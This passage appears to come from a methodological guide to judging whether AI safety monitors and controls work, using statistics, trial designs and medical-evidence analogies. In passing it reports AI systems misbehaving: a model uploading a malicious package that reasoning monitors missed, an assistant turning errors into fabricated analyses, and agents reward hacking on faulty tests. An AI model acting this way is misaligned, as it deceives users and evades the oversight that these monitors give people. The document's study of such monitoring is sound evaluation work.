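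The sign test ignores the size of each fall, so it can miss an effect that a t-test would detect. But it also assumes that incidents are equally likely to rise or fall if the tool does nothing, which often overstates the evidence for the tool. In the earlier example, companies with a true average of 10 incidents a month bought a useless monitor after a month with 15 or more. Each had about a 95% chance of fewer incidents the next month, so the chance that any five of them would all improve was about three in four.

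The five results also have to be independent. If the vendor moved all its customers to a better model on the same day, all five results may have improved for that reason.

### Fifteen organisations and a score that had to improve

In *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity*, incidents fell by an average of 35% across 15 organisations, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. The 95% interval for the average fall is therefore about 25% to 45%, but the prediction interval for a sixteenth organisation is much wider, from a 5% rise to a 75% fall.

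The average reduction of 35% doesn't describe any of the 15 organisations very well. Incidents fell by 4% to 9% in the four finance organisations and by 38% to 51% in the other eleven. A bank should therefore expect a reduction much smaller than 35%. It can't be confident of any benefit, because each of the four finance organisations recorded only one fewer incident after the change, for example 19 instead of 20.

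The study attributes the smaller falls in finance organisations to the stricter controls and better monitoring they already had, which left less to improve. It also suggests that better logging in other organisations may account for part of their larger falls. That seems unlikely, because better logging normally increases the number of recorded incidents.

The researchers also calculated a likelihood score from 0 to 1 for each organisation, using measurements such as unregistered devices, privileged accounts and the extent of logging. The system then recommended ways to improve those same measurements. An organisation that registered its devices and expanded its logging got a better score whether or not attacks became less likely. The researchers acknowledge that the improvement is "guaranteed by design" when organisations follow the advice.

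The finance results show that the score can fall much more than the number of incidents. Scores fell by about half, while incidents fell by 4% to 9%. At one organisation, the score dropped from 0.535 to 0.250, and incidents went from 20 to 19.

As a check, the researchers compared scores from before the changes with incident counts from the same period and found a correlation of 0.74. This correlation supports using the score to identify organisations with many incidents, but it doesn't show that lowering the score prevents incidents. An AI governance tool that scores companies on how many of the tool's recommendations they have adopted has the same weakness.

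### When there are no incidents at all

A vendor may report that none of its customers has had a serious incident. If n independent runs produce no incidents, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). This is because the chance of seeing no incidents at rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero incidents in 3,000 independent runs therefore rules out rates above roughly 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

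The rule assumes that someone would have noticed any incident. If the detection probability is d, the limit becomes 3/(n × d), so with 20% detection the same clean record rules out only rates above 1 in 200. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries in a city, where no reports from 99% of residents mean much more than no reports from 10%. If nobody knows the detection probability, the clean record sets no useful limit.

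The runs must also be independent. If the 3,000 runs come from three deployments whose incident rates vary enough to give a correlation of 0.05 between runs in the same deployment, the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 1.3%. The 1.3% comes from a beta-binomial model, which gives each deployment its own incident rate. Kaur recommends this kind of model over putting the effective sample size into the ordinary formula.

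When each deployment counts as one observation, a handful of them sets only a very loose upper limit on the rate of serious incidents. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three only for samples larger than 30, but an exact calculation works for any sample size. Three deployments without a serious incident are compatible with up to 63% of similar deployments having one over the same length of time. A single company can calculate the limit from the length of time observed instead of the number of deployments. Six months without a serious incident rules out only rates above about six a year, so a company that used to have two a year may still have the same underlying rate.

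Clean results can still be strong evidence about common problems. Kaur considers a test in which a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. That result shifts the odds by a factor of about 14 towards a harmful-answer rate of 0.5% rather than 1%. If the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3.

### Who gets studied first

So far the calculations have assumed that the deployments are typical, but early ones often aren't. Allcott (2015) showed this for an American energy-saving programme in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*. The company Opower sent households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and gave advice on saving energy. By February 2013 it had run 111 randomised trials with 58 electricity companies and 8.6 million households, so chance and the lack of a control group can't explain why the early deployments were atypical.

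| | Electricity saved |
|---|---|
| First 10 sites, actual effect | 1.67% |
| Next 101 sites, actual effect | 1.26% |
| Next 101 sites, predicted from the first 10 | 1.66% or 1.92% |
| First 10 sites, before-and-after estimate | 2.92% |

The two predictions, which adjusted for known differences between households in different ways, were 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high. They used data from more than 500,000 households, so the error came from which sites went first, not from having too few households. Across all 111 sites, the effect ranged from 0.50% to 2.63%.

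This result arose without any manipulation. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 electricity companies to sign up the first ten. Companies in richer and more environmentalist areas were keener to join, and their customers responded more to the letters. Many companies also sensibly started with the households that used the most electricity.

Even after a weather adjustment, the before-and-after estimate overstated the effect at the first ten sites by 1.25 points, two to three times the errors from relying on early sites. Allcott found that, for this programme, randomised results from other places predicted a site's effect better than an uncontrolled estimate from the site itself. A company considering an AI monitor might likewise learn more from a competitor's randomised trial than from its own before-and-after figures, though one energy programme is weak evidence for a general rule.

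In a more worrying example from medicine, two large trials in the 1990s supported an operation to clear a hardened artery in the neck. The trials accepted only surgeons who had experience with the operation and a low death rate. Use of the operation nearly doubled afterwards. Allcott cites a later study that found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

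AI companies that volunteer for a pilot may similarly have engineers with time to tune the monitor and staff who read every alert. But selection can also make a tool look worse. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) cites a federal reading programme whose average effect was significantly smaller in hand-picked districts than in all funded districts. Careful AI companies may be the first to buy a monitor and have the fewest incidents left to prevent, like the finance organisations in the cybersecurity study.

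A vendor's showcase customers are a more extreme selection, because the vendor chooses them after seeing the results. Suppose a monitor has no effect, and the change in incidents among its 20 customers varies by chance with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The three best customers will show an average fall of about 44%. If the vendor publishes only those three, the monitor will look slightly better than the product in the earlier example.

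Buyers should therefore ask the vendor how many customers have installed the tool, including those who have since dropped it, and request results from all of them. If that is too much to collect, the vendor can draw a random sample from the full list. Sampling at random within groups, such as large and small customers, makes the sample more representative. The vendor can replace a customer that refuses with another from the same group, but the results will still be biased if the customers that refuse are the ones with bad results.

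### What a single deployment can establish

One deployment is enough to show that something is feasible, such as running a monitor on a busy coding agent without slowing it noticeably. The same monitor may be too slow for another system.

Common side effects also appear quickly. If a monitor wrongly blocks one run in ten, there is a 96% chance of seeing at least one wrongful block in 30 runs. A single deployment can't rule out rare side effects, or those that occur only in types of work it doesn't include.

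A single failure can refute a general claim. Anthropic's reasoning monitors missed the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded, which shows that such monitors don't catch every serious attack. Kaur similarly argues that a harmful answer testers can reproduce shows that the model can give it, but that a different approach might still succeed however many tests come back clean.

### When the mechanism carries over

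A few deployments can support a wider conclusion if researchers know why the tool worked and can check whether the same conditions hold elsewhere. A monitor that alerts staff prevents an incident only if the attempt leaves a trace in the logs, the monitor flags it, the alert arrives in time, and someone acts on it. Suppose the chances of these steps at the first company are 90%, 70%, 90% and 80%, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. The monitor then prevents about 45% of incidents. At a second company where nobody reads alerts at night, the last figure might be 30%, and the monitor would prevent only about 17%.

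The second company can estimate most of these figures without waiting for real incidents, for example by planting simulated ones and timing the response. These estimates are likely to be more useful than the average result at three other companies. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) recommends identifying the differences that could change the effect before a study begins, and choosing sites that guard against them. If night cover matters, at least one of the three test companies should lack it.

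Knowing part of the mechanism can also mislead. In Allcott's data from the first ten sites, homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes, which makes sense because they can cut their electricity use by turning down the thermostat. Electric heating was more common at the later sites, so one of the predictions of savings rose from 1.67% to 1.92%. The actual effect fell to 1.26% because other differences, many of which Allcott couldn't measure, outweighed the difference in heating.

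A measure's results generalise more safely when the measure depends on fewer conditions. Completely disconnecting a test environment from the internet stops a model from reaching outside systems, whichever company runs the test. The effectiveness of a monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on how the model writes, how accurately that writing reflects its actual reasoning, and what staff do with the alerts. All three can change with a new customer or model.

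## What can be built into a rollout to make its result stronger?

A company that hasn't yet introduced a tool can still choose when and where to start it and what to record beforehand. These choices can rule out explanations that no later analysis could, and some of them cost very little:

| Addition | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode before launch | A change in detection | A delay before the tool protects anyone |
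| Rules fixed in advance | Convenient choices of period or outcome | Some writing before launch |
| Outcomes the tool shouldn't affect | Changes that affect every kind of incident | More incidents to record |
| Switching the tool off and on | Trends and one-off events | Periods without protection |
| Staggered start dates | Changes that reach all teams at once | Some teams wait |
| Randomising sessions, teams or time slots | Most rival explanations | Some work goes unprotected |

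### Shadow mode

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends running a new system in shadow mode, where its verdicts have no effect, and then launching it on a small share of the traffic. The shadow period gives the company a baseline measured with the same monitor it uses after launch, so it doesn't have to reconstruct one from old logs.

Shadow mode also shows how often a tool would interfere with people's use of a system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter for harmful requests that Anthropic ran in shadow mode on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The filter would have refused 0.05% of queries. A shadow period for a tool like Governor would record where each warning would have appeared, providing the comparison Deng lacked.

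The shadow period still comes before the live one, so it doesn't protect against concurrent changes. It can also make the tool look less effective. If a shadow verdict reveals a serious fault, staff should fix it immediately, which will reduce incidents before the tool goes live.

### Wei Wu's observer

Wei Wu, an independent researcher, combined shadow mode with rules fixed in advance, in a system whose automated checks had a poor record. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 incidents from April to June 2026 in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. In each, something had failed while the automated checks reported no problem. A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the incidents.

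Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the existing checks would have fully prevented none of them. Wu judged that checks added afterwards would block 13 of the 15 (87%) from happening again. The zero is partly due to how the incidents were selected, because any that the checks had caught in time wouldn't be in the collection. The 87% is an assessment of the new checks, not a count of repeats they stopped.

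*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an automated observer that takes over some of the reading. It looks for cases in which the assistant turns an internal error into fluent, false output. In one earlier incident, the assistant received error messages instead of news and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that didn't exist. Every morning, the observer checks the output against five fixed rules. If the output triggers one, a language model judges the text and has to quote its evidence word for word.

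In offline tests, the fixed rules caught all six known failures and flagged none of four sound texts, but they missed all four failures of a new kind. Neither result is surprising, because Wu had written the rules from past incidents and chosen new cases that no rule covered. The tests didn't include the language model, which might have recognised some of the new failures, but it runs only after a rule has fired.

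Before reading the shadow data, Wu set three conditions for letting the observer's verdicts affect quality scores and alert a person:

- No systematic false alarm remains unfixed.
- The observer has found at least one real failure, or the shadow period has been clean.
- A clean day requires practically no calls to the language model.

Shadow mode exposed a faulty rule before the official window opened. On its first run, the observer misclassified a repeated star-rating field as filler text, and Wu fixed the rule that day. The 26-day window from 30 June to 25 July then passed without a verdict, so the observer met all three conditions and went live.

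Meeting the conditions for promotion couldn't show that the observer worked, because an observer that was switched off would also have raised no false alarms, had a clean window and cost nothing. Wu argues that promoting a quiet detector adds no noise and that returning it to shadow mode means changing a single setting, which is a reasonable case for going live.

The live period also produced no verdicts. It covered 12 of the planned 14 days, because the rules excluded the first day and the computer was shut down on the last. Precision is the share of verdicts that are correct, so here it was zero divided by zero. Wu reported it as undefined rather than announcing that the observer had raised no false alarms in live use.

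Twelve quiet days are weak evidence. Only 3 of the 24 incidents Wu had labelled by then were fully within the observer's reach, and nearly all 24 came from a period of about eight weeks. At that rate, 12 days would contain no such incident about half the time.

By 5 October the observer had run live for another 56 days without a verdict. At the old rate, the chance of going all 68 days without an incident it could catch was only about 3%, so either these failures had become rarer or the observer was missing them. It missed at least one, an invented credibility label for the sources in a nightly summary, which a person noticed on 18 August. None of the five rules could detect it, and Wu added a sixth the same day.

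### Checking that the tool was running

On its first day in live mode, the observer still had no effect on quality scores, just as in shadow mode, although the daily report was labelled as affecting them. The software added the observer's verdicts to the list of problems only after preparing the text used for scoring. A code audit found the fault that day. The incident counts could not have revealed it, because there were no verdicts to pass on.

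Wu had caught a similar fault before launch. The program that starts the observer never loaded the file containing the switch between shadow and live mode, so the observer would have stayed in shadow mode indefinitely. In the earlier study, 67 automated checks had run empty code for months and passed every time.

A study has to show which days the tool was running. The log should record how many items the tool examined, since a report of no problems looks the same whether the tool read 500 items or none. Wu disabled each rule in turn to confirm that a known failure would then go undetected. This is a good test of the rules, but it doesn't test their connection to the live system. Planting a known incident and following it through to the alert tests both.

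Without these checks, the estimate can be too low or too high. If a monitor that prevents 40% of incidents runs on only half the days, incidents fall by 20% and the monitor looks half as effective as it is. If incidents fall while the monitor is disconnected, the company may wrongly credit the monitor.

### What fixing the rules in advance achieves

Pre-registration, which means writing down the outcomes, dates and analysis before seeing the data, prevents a company from searching for a flattering result. Suppose an agent averages 10 incidents a month and its new monitor has no effect. If the company chose in advance which month to report, there is a 13% chance that the month has six incidents or fewer, an apparent fall of at least 40%. If it can pick the best of the first six months, the chance rises to 57%. Choosing among several outcomes as well would raise it further.

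Wu's rules excluded the day of the switch because the log didn't yet record which mode the observer was in, even though that day would have made the best story. They also required Wu to report a quiet period as an absence of evidence. Wu says the rules were fixed before the live window opened, but dates them to 31 July, five days after the first live day. This probably made no difference because there were no verdicts to interpret, but it could have in a busier week.

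*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says an independent party should confirm that the pre-registered plan is complete and was timestamped before data collection. It adds that pre-registration is weak protection against selective reporting if researchers don't disclose the outcomes. A company that registers ten evaluations privately and publishes only the best two gains little credibility from registering them.

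Pre-registration also can't show what would have happened without the observer. Wu had strengthened the assistant's other defences after the spring incidents, so failures might have become rarer anyway, and no rule about dates or exclusions could separate the observer's effect from theirs. Pre-registration doesn't make the judges independent either. Wu and Claude, an AI collaborator, built the observer, ran the study and wrote it up.

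### Outcomes the tool shouldn't affect

A company can check for concurrent changes by also counting incidents that the tool cannot prevent. Suppose a monitor checks for agents deleting the wrong files but not for emails sent to the wrong person. After launch, wrong deletions fall from 40 to 20 and wrong emails from 30 to 24. The 20% fall in emails must have another cause, such as a better model or less use. If that cause also reduced deletions by 20%, there would have been 32 without the monitor, so the monitor prevented 12 rather than 20.

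The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the email counts are also uncertain. The simple comparison gives a fall of 50%, with a 95% interval from 14% to 71%. The corrected fall is 37.5%, with an interval from a 71% fall to a 33% rise.

The second outcome has to respond to the same outside influences as the first. If the company bought the monitor because of an unusually bad month for deletions, wrong emails won't show the same regression to the mean. If the monitor makes employees more careful in general, it will reduce wrong emails too, and the correction will hide part of its benefit.

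In Wu's records, 16 of the 24 labelled incidents, such as a job that someone forgot to schedule, left nothing in the assistant's output for the observer to read. These incidents are a natural candidate for comparison. But Wu's series of code audits between mid-August and the end of September uncovered many more faults of this kind. The audits would have raised the number found after launch, so these faults would be a fair comparison only if Wu counted those found by the same methods in both periods.

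### Switching the tool off and on

If incidents fall when a monitor starts, rise when it stops and fall again when it restarts, a single outside event can't easily explain the pattern. When the monitor is "off", it should run in shadow mode, recording incidents without acting on them, so that detection stays the same throughout.

The schedule should be random, because a company that chose it could switch the monitor off in weeks it expected to be quiet. Randomising also gives a simple significance test. If the monitor does nothing, the incident counts would have been the same under any schedule. The p-value is therefore the share of possible schedules that would have shown a difference at least as large as the real one, and it can't be lower than one divided by the number of schedules. Over 12 weeks, with the monitor on for half of them, the length of each block makes a big difference:

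| Length of each block | Number of blocks | Possible schedules | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 12 | 924 | 0.1% |
| 2 weeks | 6 | 20 | 5% |
| 3 weeks | 4 | 6 | 17% |

The number of sessions doesn't appear in the table. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) also notes that these experiments can produce many observations but relatively few independent assignments.

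Short blocks therefore have an advantage, but the effect of one block can carry over into the next. Engineers who have learned not to give agents risky permissions won't forget that as soon as the monitor is turned off. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes the trade-off between switching often and leaving enough time for earlier effects to fade. Excluding the first day or two of each block from the analysis helps, but it discards some data. If the monitor has taught people lasting habits, incidents may never return to their old level when it is off, which would make an effective monitor look useless.

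### Staggered start dates

Many companies already introduce a tool one team at a time, and drawing the order at random can make the rollout a much better study. Medical researchers call this design a stepped-wedge trial. At each step, the teams still waiting serve as a temporary control group. Those teams should run the tool in shadow mode until their turn, so that it counts incidents in every team from the start.

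Suppose four teams start a monitor in months 2, 3, 4 and 5. The table shows their incidents, with the months under the live monitor in bold:

| Team | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | **12** | **11** | **8** | **9** |
| B | 16 | 17 | **9** | **7** | **6** |
| C | 24 | 22 | 23 | **11** | **12** |
| D | 18 | 19 | 18 | 14 | **7** |

Each team's incidents drop sharply in the month it starts using the monitor. A new model released in one of those months couldn't explain four drops in four different months. Incidents do seem to have fallen across teams in month 4, when team D went from 18 to 14 without the monitor. Team C's incidents fell by 12 that month, so the monitor itself probably prevented closer to 8.

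To test significance, the company can subtract each team's average after its start from its average before. The mean fall across the four teams is 10.2 incidents a month. *Novel Methods for the Analysis of Stepped Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials* (2019) calculates the p-value by repeating such an estimate for other possible orders. Four teams can take the four dates in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Recalculating as if the teams had started in each of the other 23 orders gives mean falls between 5.6 and 8.9. The real order therefore gives the largest fall of the 24, and the one-sided p-value is 1/24, or 4.2%.

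If four teams adopt the measure in random order, there are 24 possible orders, so the p-value cannot be lower than about 4%, however large the effect and however many sessions each team ran. With three teams there are only six orders, and the minimum is 17%. With five it is 0.8%. *Randomization inference on cell effects under absorbing treatment onset* (Chen, 2026) shows that the range of possible start dates limits such tests more than the length of the record does. If each of the four teams drew its own start date from ten possible weeks, there would be 10,000 combinations.

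Few trials have many units. Chen cites 61 stepped-wedge trials with two to six clusters each. *Minimum number of clusters and comparison of analysis methods* found in simulations that with so few clusters, none of the common statistical models was both unbiased and kept its false-positive rate at 5%. That is a good reason to use the permutation test, but Chen warns that a significant result shows only that the measure had some effect somewhere, not that the effect was large or lasted.

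The random draw is easy to skip because managers want the team with the most incidents to go first. That team's count would probably have fallen even without the measure. In *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015) argue that randomising removes this kind of systematic bias. They were responding to a hospital study that had not randomised, for ethical and logistical reasons.

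Practical limits can reduce the number of possible rollout orders. *A mixed methods protocol to evaluate the effect and cost-effectiveness* describes a plan to introduce an electronic diagnosis tool in eight districts of Burkina Faso, one at a time. There are 40,320 possible orders for eight districts, but the researchers ruled some out because another health programme was about to start in four of them.

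Some of the districts that were still waiting were then exposed to the intervention (contamination). *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI* counts them as controls in its main analysis and leaves them out for the affected period in a second one. The main analysis preserves the random comparison but tends to understate the effect. The second is closer to a comparison with districts that did not have the intervention, but the remaining districts are no longer a random selection.

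### Randomising within the same period

The strongest option is to run the tool on a random share of the work while the rest goes on without it. Both groups then use the same model in the same weeks, and an outside event or a bad month before launch affects both equally.

Random assignment is much easier in software than in medicine. A few lines of code can randomly assign each new session to one of two groups, whereas researchers running a clinical trial have to recruit patients and follow them for months or years. The logs record outcomes for both groups automatically, and the company can end the experiment in seconds by changing a setting.

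The control group doesn't have to be large if incidents are common. Suppose an agent would cause 1,000 minor incidents a month without a monitor, and the monitor halves them:

| Share without the monitor | Incidents the monitor could have prevented | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 42% to 57% |
| 5% | 25 | 33% to 63% |

With the smaller group, a tenth as many avoidable incidents occur, and the result is still clear enough to act on. Neither split would give a useful result for serious incidents that occur a few times a year.

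Randomising by session can contaminate the control group, because the same people work in monitored and unmonitored sessions. Suppose a monitor covering every session would cut incidents from 100 to 60, with 20 prevented by engineers taking more care and 20 by blocking. If only a random selection of sessions is monitored, the engineers will probably be careful in all of them. The rate would then be 80 in unmonitored sessions and 60 in monitored ones, so the measured fall would be 25% instead of 40%. Randomising whole teams, or time slots long enough for habits to change, would capture more of the effect but leave far fewer units to compare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises choosing the unit to match how participants influence each other, and keeping the model version fixed.

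Agents can influence each other too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents in teams could open a file showing their teammates' code and whether it had been accepted. If a monitor watched only half of such a team, the other half could learn from its effects.

The same experiments show how easily two groups can differ in ways the researchers didn't intend. In the first round, 33% of agents in teams cheated on a faulty test, compared with 7% of agents working alone, even though the shared file was still empty. The researchers traced the gap to a line, given only to the teams, stating that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. A company should check that its two groups get identical prompts apart from the measure itself.

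Randomising helps outsiders only if the company publishes the result. *SIRF* (2026), which describes a risk-control system in commercial use, reports how its production test assigned traffic but withholds the traffic volumes and confidence intervals. It presents the test as a sign that the system works in production, not as a measurement of the system's effect.

### When withholding a measure is unacceptable

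Some measures are too important to withhold, even briefly. Meta leaves a small amount of rule-breaking content up as a baseline for measuring its enforcement, but removes it within seven days. It never delays enforcement against severe violations such as child exploitation imagery.

TikTok went much further in 2021, according to a confidential company document that Bloomberg reported on in August 2026. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* summarises the report. TikTok changed its algorithm so that users would see fewer harmful posts in a row, but kept 10% of US users on the old version for up to a year. One of those users was a 16-year-old whose feed showed him content about suicide and self-harm. He died by suicide in February 2022, and nobody can know whether the new version would have saved him. The company's review recommended a control group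 of less than 1% and a limit of seven days. TikTok says that the test was routine and that it has since refined its testing.

The experiment was hard to justify even apart from its size and length. It included minors, and it exposed the control group to a risk for a commercial purpose, to find out whether the safer feed made people use the app less.

Deceiving the control group makes matters worse. The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment* reports a claim in New York's lawsuit that thousands of TikTok users who switched on a tool to reset their recommendations got a version that did nothing. Patients in a placebo trial normally know they may get the placebo, but these users allegedly believed they had the real tool. An employee had objected that a placebo conflicted with the purpose of the feature. TikTok has broadly denied the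 state's allegations.

An AI company can often run an experiment without switching a safety measure off. It can compare two versions of the measure, such as an old monitor and its replacement. It can also keep blocking the most dangerous actions everywhere and randomise only how the monitor handles borderline ones, for example whether it stops a suspicious file change or just logs it. Neither experiment shows what would happen without any monitor, but a company that would never switch its monitor off doesn't need to know that.

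## When is an uncontrolled result strong enough to act on?

A company often has to decide whether to keep a safety measure based only on a before-and-after comparison. Health researchers face the same problem when hospitals reorganise their services, and they disagree about whether such a comparison should count as evidence at all.

### Should these studies count?

Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence, and its EPOC group reviews studies of how health services are organised. The group's *What study designs can be considered for inclusion in an EPOC review* (2017) strongly discourages reviewers from using uncontrolled before-and-after studies, because it is "difficult, if not impossible" to attribute causation from them.

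Goodacre (2015), in *Uncontrolled before-after studies*, supports this position with an example from emergency medicine. Before-and-after data suggested that clot-dissolving drugs saved lives in cardiac arrest. Randomised data later showed that the drugs didn't reduce deaths and caused more bleeding in the brain.

In 2007 Andrew Auerbach, Seth Landefeld and Kaveh Shojania made a similar case about programmes to improve hospital care. They agreed that the need was urgent, but Auerbach said that testing in successive phases provides "safeguards that prevent harm" (UCSF, 2007).

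In *The Science of Improvement*, Berwick (2008) replied that hospitals can act urgently and still gather evidence, by testing changes quickly while watching for problems. Berwick led an institute that had promoted medical emergency teams. Whether such a team works depends on a hospital's leadership, its history and how it sets up the team. A randomised trial averages over these differences, so it reveals little about why a team succeeded in one hospital and failed in another. The people making the change usually know more about that than outside evaluators do.

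Berwick also objected to treating the randomised trial of emergency teams as proof that they fail. Its designers expected 30 events per 1,000 admissions but saw fewer than 7, so the trial was far too small to settle the question. But an inconclusive trial doesn't make the successes reported without a control group more reliable, especially as many of the trial's control hospitals also improved.

The two sides agree in part, since neither defends comparing a single measurement before an intervention with a single one after as a good design. Berwick's preferred methods include time series and process control, which tracks an outcome continuously to separate real changes from ordinary variation. Cochrane EPOC also accepts interrupted time series if they have at least three measurements before the intervention and three after.

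The sources disagree about what to do when a better study seems impractical. Goodacre accepts in an editorial that randomising individual patients to a new service may be impossible, but points out that researchers can randomise periods of time instead. The journal that published the editorial still accepts uncontrolled studies in exceptional cases, such as when nobody would otherwise evaluate a national policy. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid Cycle Randomized Testing* (2019) describes a New York hospital system that began running quick randomised tests of its existing programmes, which weakens the argument that trials are too slow for everyday management.

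People disagree partly because they are asking different questions. A written answer in the National Academies' *Appendix C*, from a workshop on improving health care, distinguishes research that seeks general conclusions from evaluation that informs a decision in one place. A reviewer who wants to know whether monitors work in general can leave out a weak study and wait for better ones, but a company with one monitor and one result has to decide whether to act on it, so it needs to know how wrong the result could be.

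### How large the bias tends to be

*The Efficacy of Psychological, Educational, and Behavioral Treatment* (Lipsey and Wilson, 1993) collected 302 meta-analyses, each of which combined many studies of one kind of treatment. Forty-five of them allowed a comparison between one-group before-and-after studies and studies with a control group. The average effect was 0.76 standard deviations in the one-group studies, 61% larger than the 0.47 in the controlled ones.

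Lack of randomisation made much less difference on average. In 74 meta-analyses, the mean effect was 0.46 in randomised studies and 0.41 in studies with a non-randomised control group. In some fields, though, the two designs could differ by a standard deviation in either direction.

Reducing every uncontrolled result by a fixed percentage would be a mistake. Across the 45 meta-analyses, the gap between one-group and controlled studies averaged 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.43, and in some fields the one-group studies showed the smaller effect.

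Part of the gap may also come from how the effect size is calculated. The same person's scores before and after treatment are correlated, so changes in scores usually vary less than the scores themselves. Dividing the average change by this smaller spread gives a larger effect size. With a correlation of 0.8, this alone would raise an effect size of 0.47 to 0.74. Lipsey and Wilson did not settle the cause, and Carlson and Schmidt (1999) later examined whether the formulas could explain the difference.

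The treatments included psychotherapy, patient education, programmes for offenders, workplace training and school teaching. Lipsey and Wilson excluded drug trials and broad policies such as school desegregation, which are probably the closest equivalent to a company-wide AI governance rule. Most of the outcomes also differed from incident counts, which can rise just because a monitor detects more. The figures are a good reason to expect one-group studies to exaggerate effects, but an AI company can't use them to estimate by how much.

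### Effects too large to need a control group

Some effects are so large and fast that a control group would add nothing. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) describes a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The mother covered the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out within ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed in for 720 ten-second periods. If we count half a success for those two hours, to avoid dividing by zero, the success rate was 1,440 times higher when the mother blew than before.

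One success could be a lucky case that somebody chose to report, so Glasziou and colleagues looked for a series of cases. In the series they found, the method worked for 15 of 19 children, and they considered that enough to recommend it without a randomised trial.

"When are randomised trials unnecessary? Picking signal from noise" suggests that an effect is probably real if it changes the rate of an outcome by a factor of more than 10 and chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. In simulations, other differences between groups had to be implausibly strong to produce ratios beyond about 5 to 10. The studies that misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene had shown ratios of only about 2. It also matters how the condition behaves without treatment. A bead stuck in a child's nose or a birthmark stays the same if nobody treats it, whereas asthma gets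 better and worse by itself, so improvement after an asthma treatment is much weaker evidence that the treatment worked.

Most AI incident counts fluctuate even when nothing is done, as asthma symptoms do. A 40% fall means the count was about 1.7 times as high before the safety measure as after it, and the count may vary by that much between ordinary months.

Anthropic reported that rivals were obtaining 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which meets the suggested threshold of a tenfold change. But that threshold is meant to rule out confounding when the outcome is easy to observe. If rivals had learned to disguise most of their extraction, the recorded amount could also have fallen tenfold.

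GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, is stricter. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out its four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high and other studies at low. Studies with no untreated group almost always drop to very low. Reviewers can raise the rating by one level if a treatment at least roughly halves or doubles a risk, and by two if it changes the risk more than fivefold, but only for studies they haven't already marked down. An ordinary before-and-after study therefore gets no credit for a large effect. GRADE does recognise treatments such as insulin for a diabetic emergency, where patients almost always did badly before and do so much better now that nobody thought a formal study worthwhile.

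GRADE also makes an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, of whom 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel within 30 days. Hardly anyone's bowel perforates spontaneously in a given month, so the study needed no control group. Similarly, a company doesn't need a control group to measure how often its monitor blocks harmless work, because the rate would be zero without the monitor.

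A larger effect from a larger dose can also strengthen a result. If a company extends a monitor from 20% of its sessions to 50% and then to all of them, and incidents fall at each step, the monitor becomes a more likely cause. But a model that improved steadily over the same months would produce the same pattern. Guyatt and colleagues give a similar example of coffee, which seemed to cause pancreatic cancer because people who drank more of it also smoked more.

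### Making an incident impossible

Among AI safety measures, removing an agent's ability to do something is the closest to removing a bead from a nostril. Suppose an agent sometimes deletes the wrong files, and developers revoke its permission to delete anything. The next day the operating system refuses all 50 of its delete requests, although such requests had always succeeded before. The developers don't need a control group to know that revoking the permission caused the refusals. They can confirm this by restoring the permission in a copy of the system and checking that a delete request succeeds.

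When an agent loses a permission, we can be certain of the effect only on the action this blocks. Suppose an agent used to destroy data 20 times a month, 15 times by deleting files and 5 times by overwriting them. After its permission to delete files is revoked, it deletes nothing but overwrites files 9 times, perhaps because it is looking for another way to free up space. The revoked permission clearly caused the fall in deletions from 15 to 0. The overall fall from 20 to 9 is an ordinary before-and-after result, because the number of overwritten files could have changed for many reasons.

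The block also has to be working, and a mistake in the set-up can leave a way around it, as happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. A company should regularly attempt the forbidden action itself and check that the system blocks it.

### What would it take to explain a 40% fall?

Most measures only make incidents less likely. For these, an evaluator can calculate how large an error would have to be to produce the whole result. The E-value, which the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, does this for confounding. If incidents fall by 40%, the rate before the measure was R = 1/0.6, or 1.67 times the rate after it, and

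E = R + √(R × (R − 1)) = 1.67 + √(1.67 × 0.67) = 2.7

Suppose the hidden cause is a risky kind of task. Such tasks could just explain the whole fall if they were 2.7 times as common before the measure as after it, and 2.7 times as likely as other tasks to cause an incident. If one ratio were smaller, the other would have to be larger.

The calculation should also allow for chance. If incidents fell from 100 to 60, the 95% interval for the fall is about 17% to 56%. The E-value for a 17% fall is only 1.7, so a much weaker confounder could make the result compatible with no effect.

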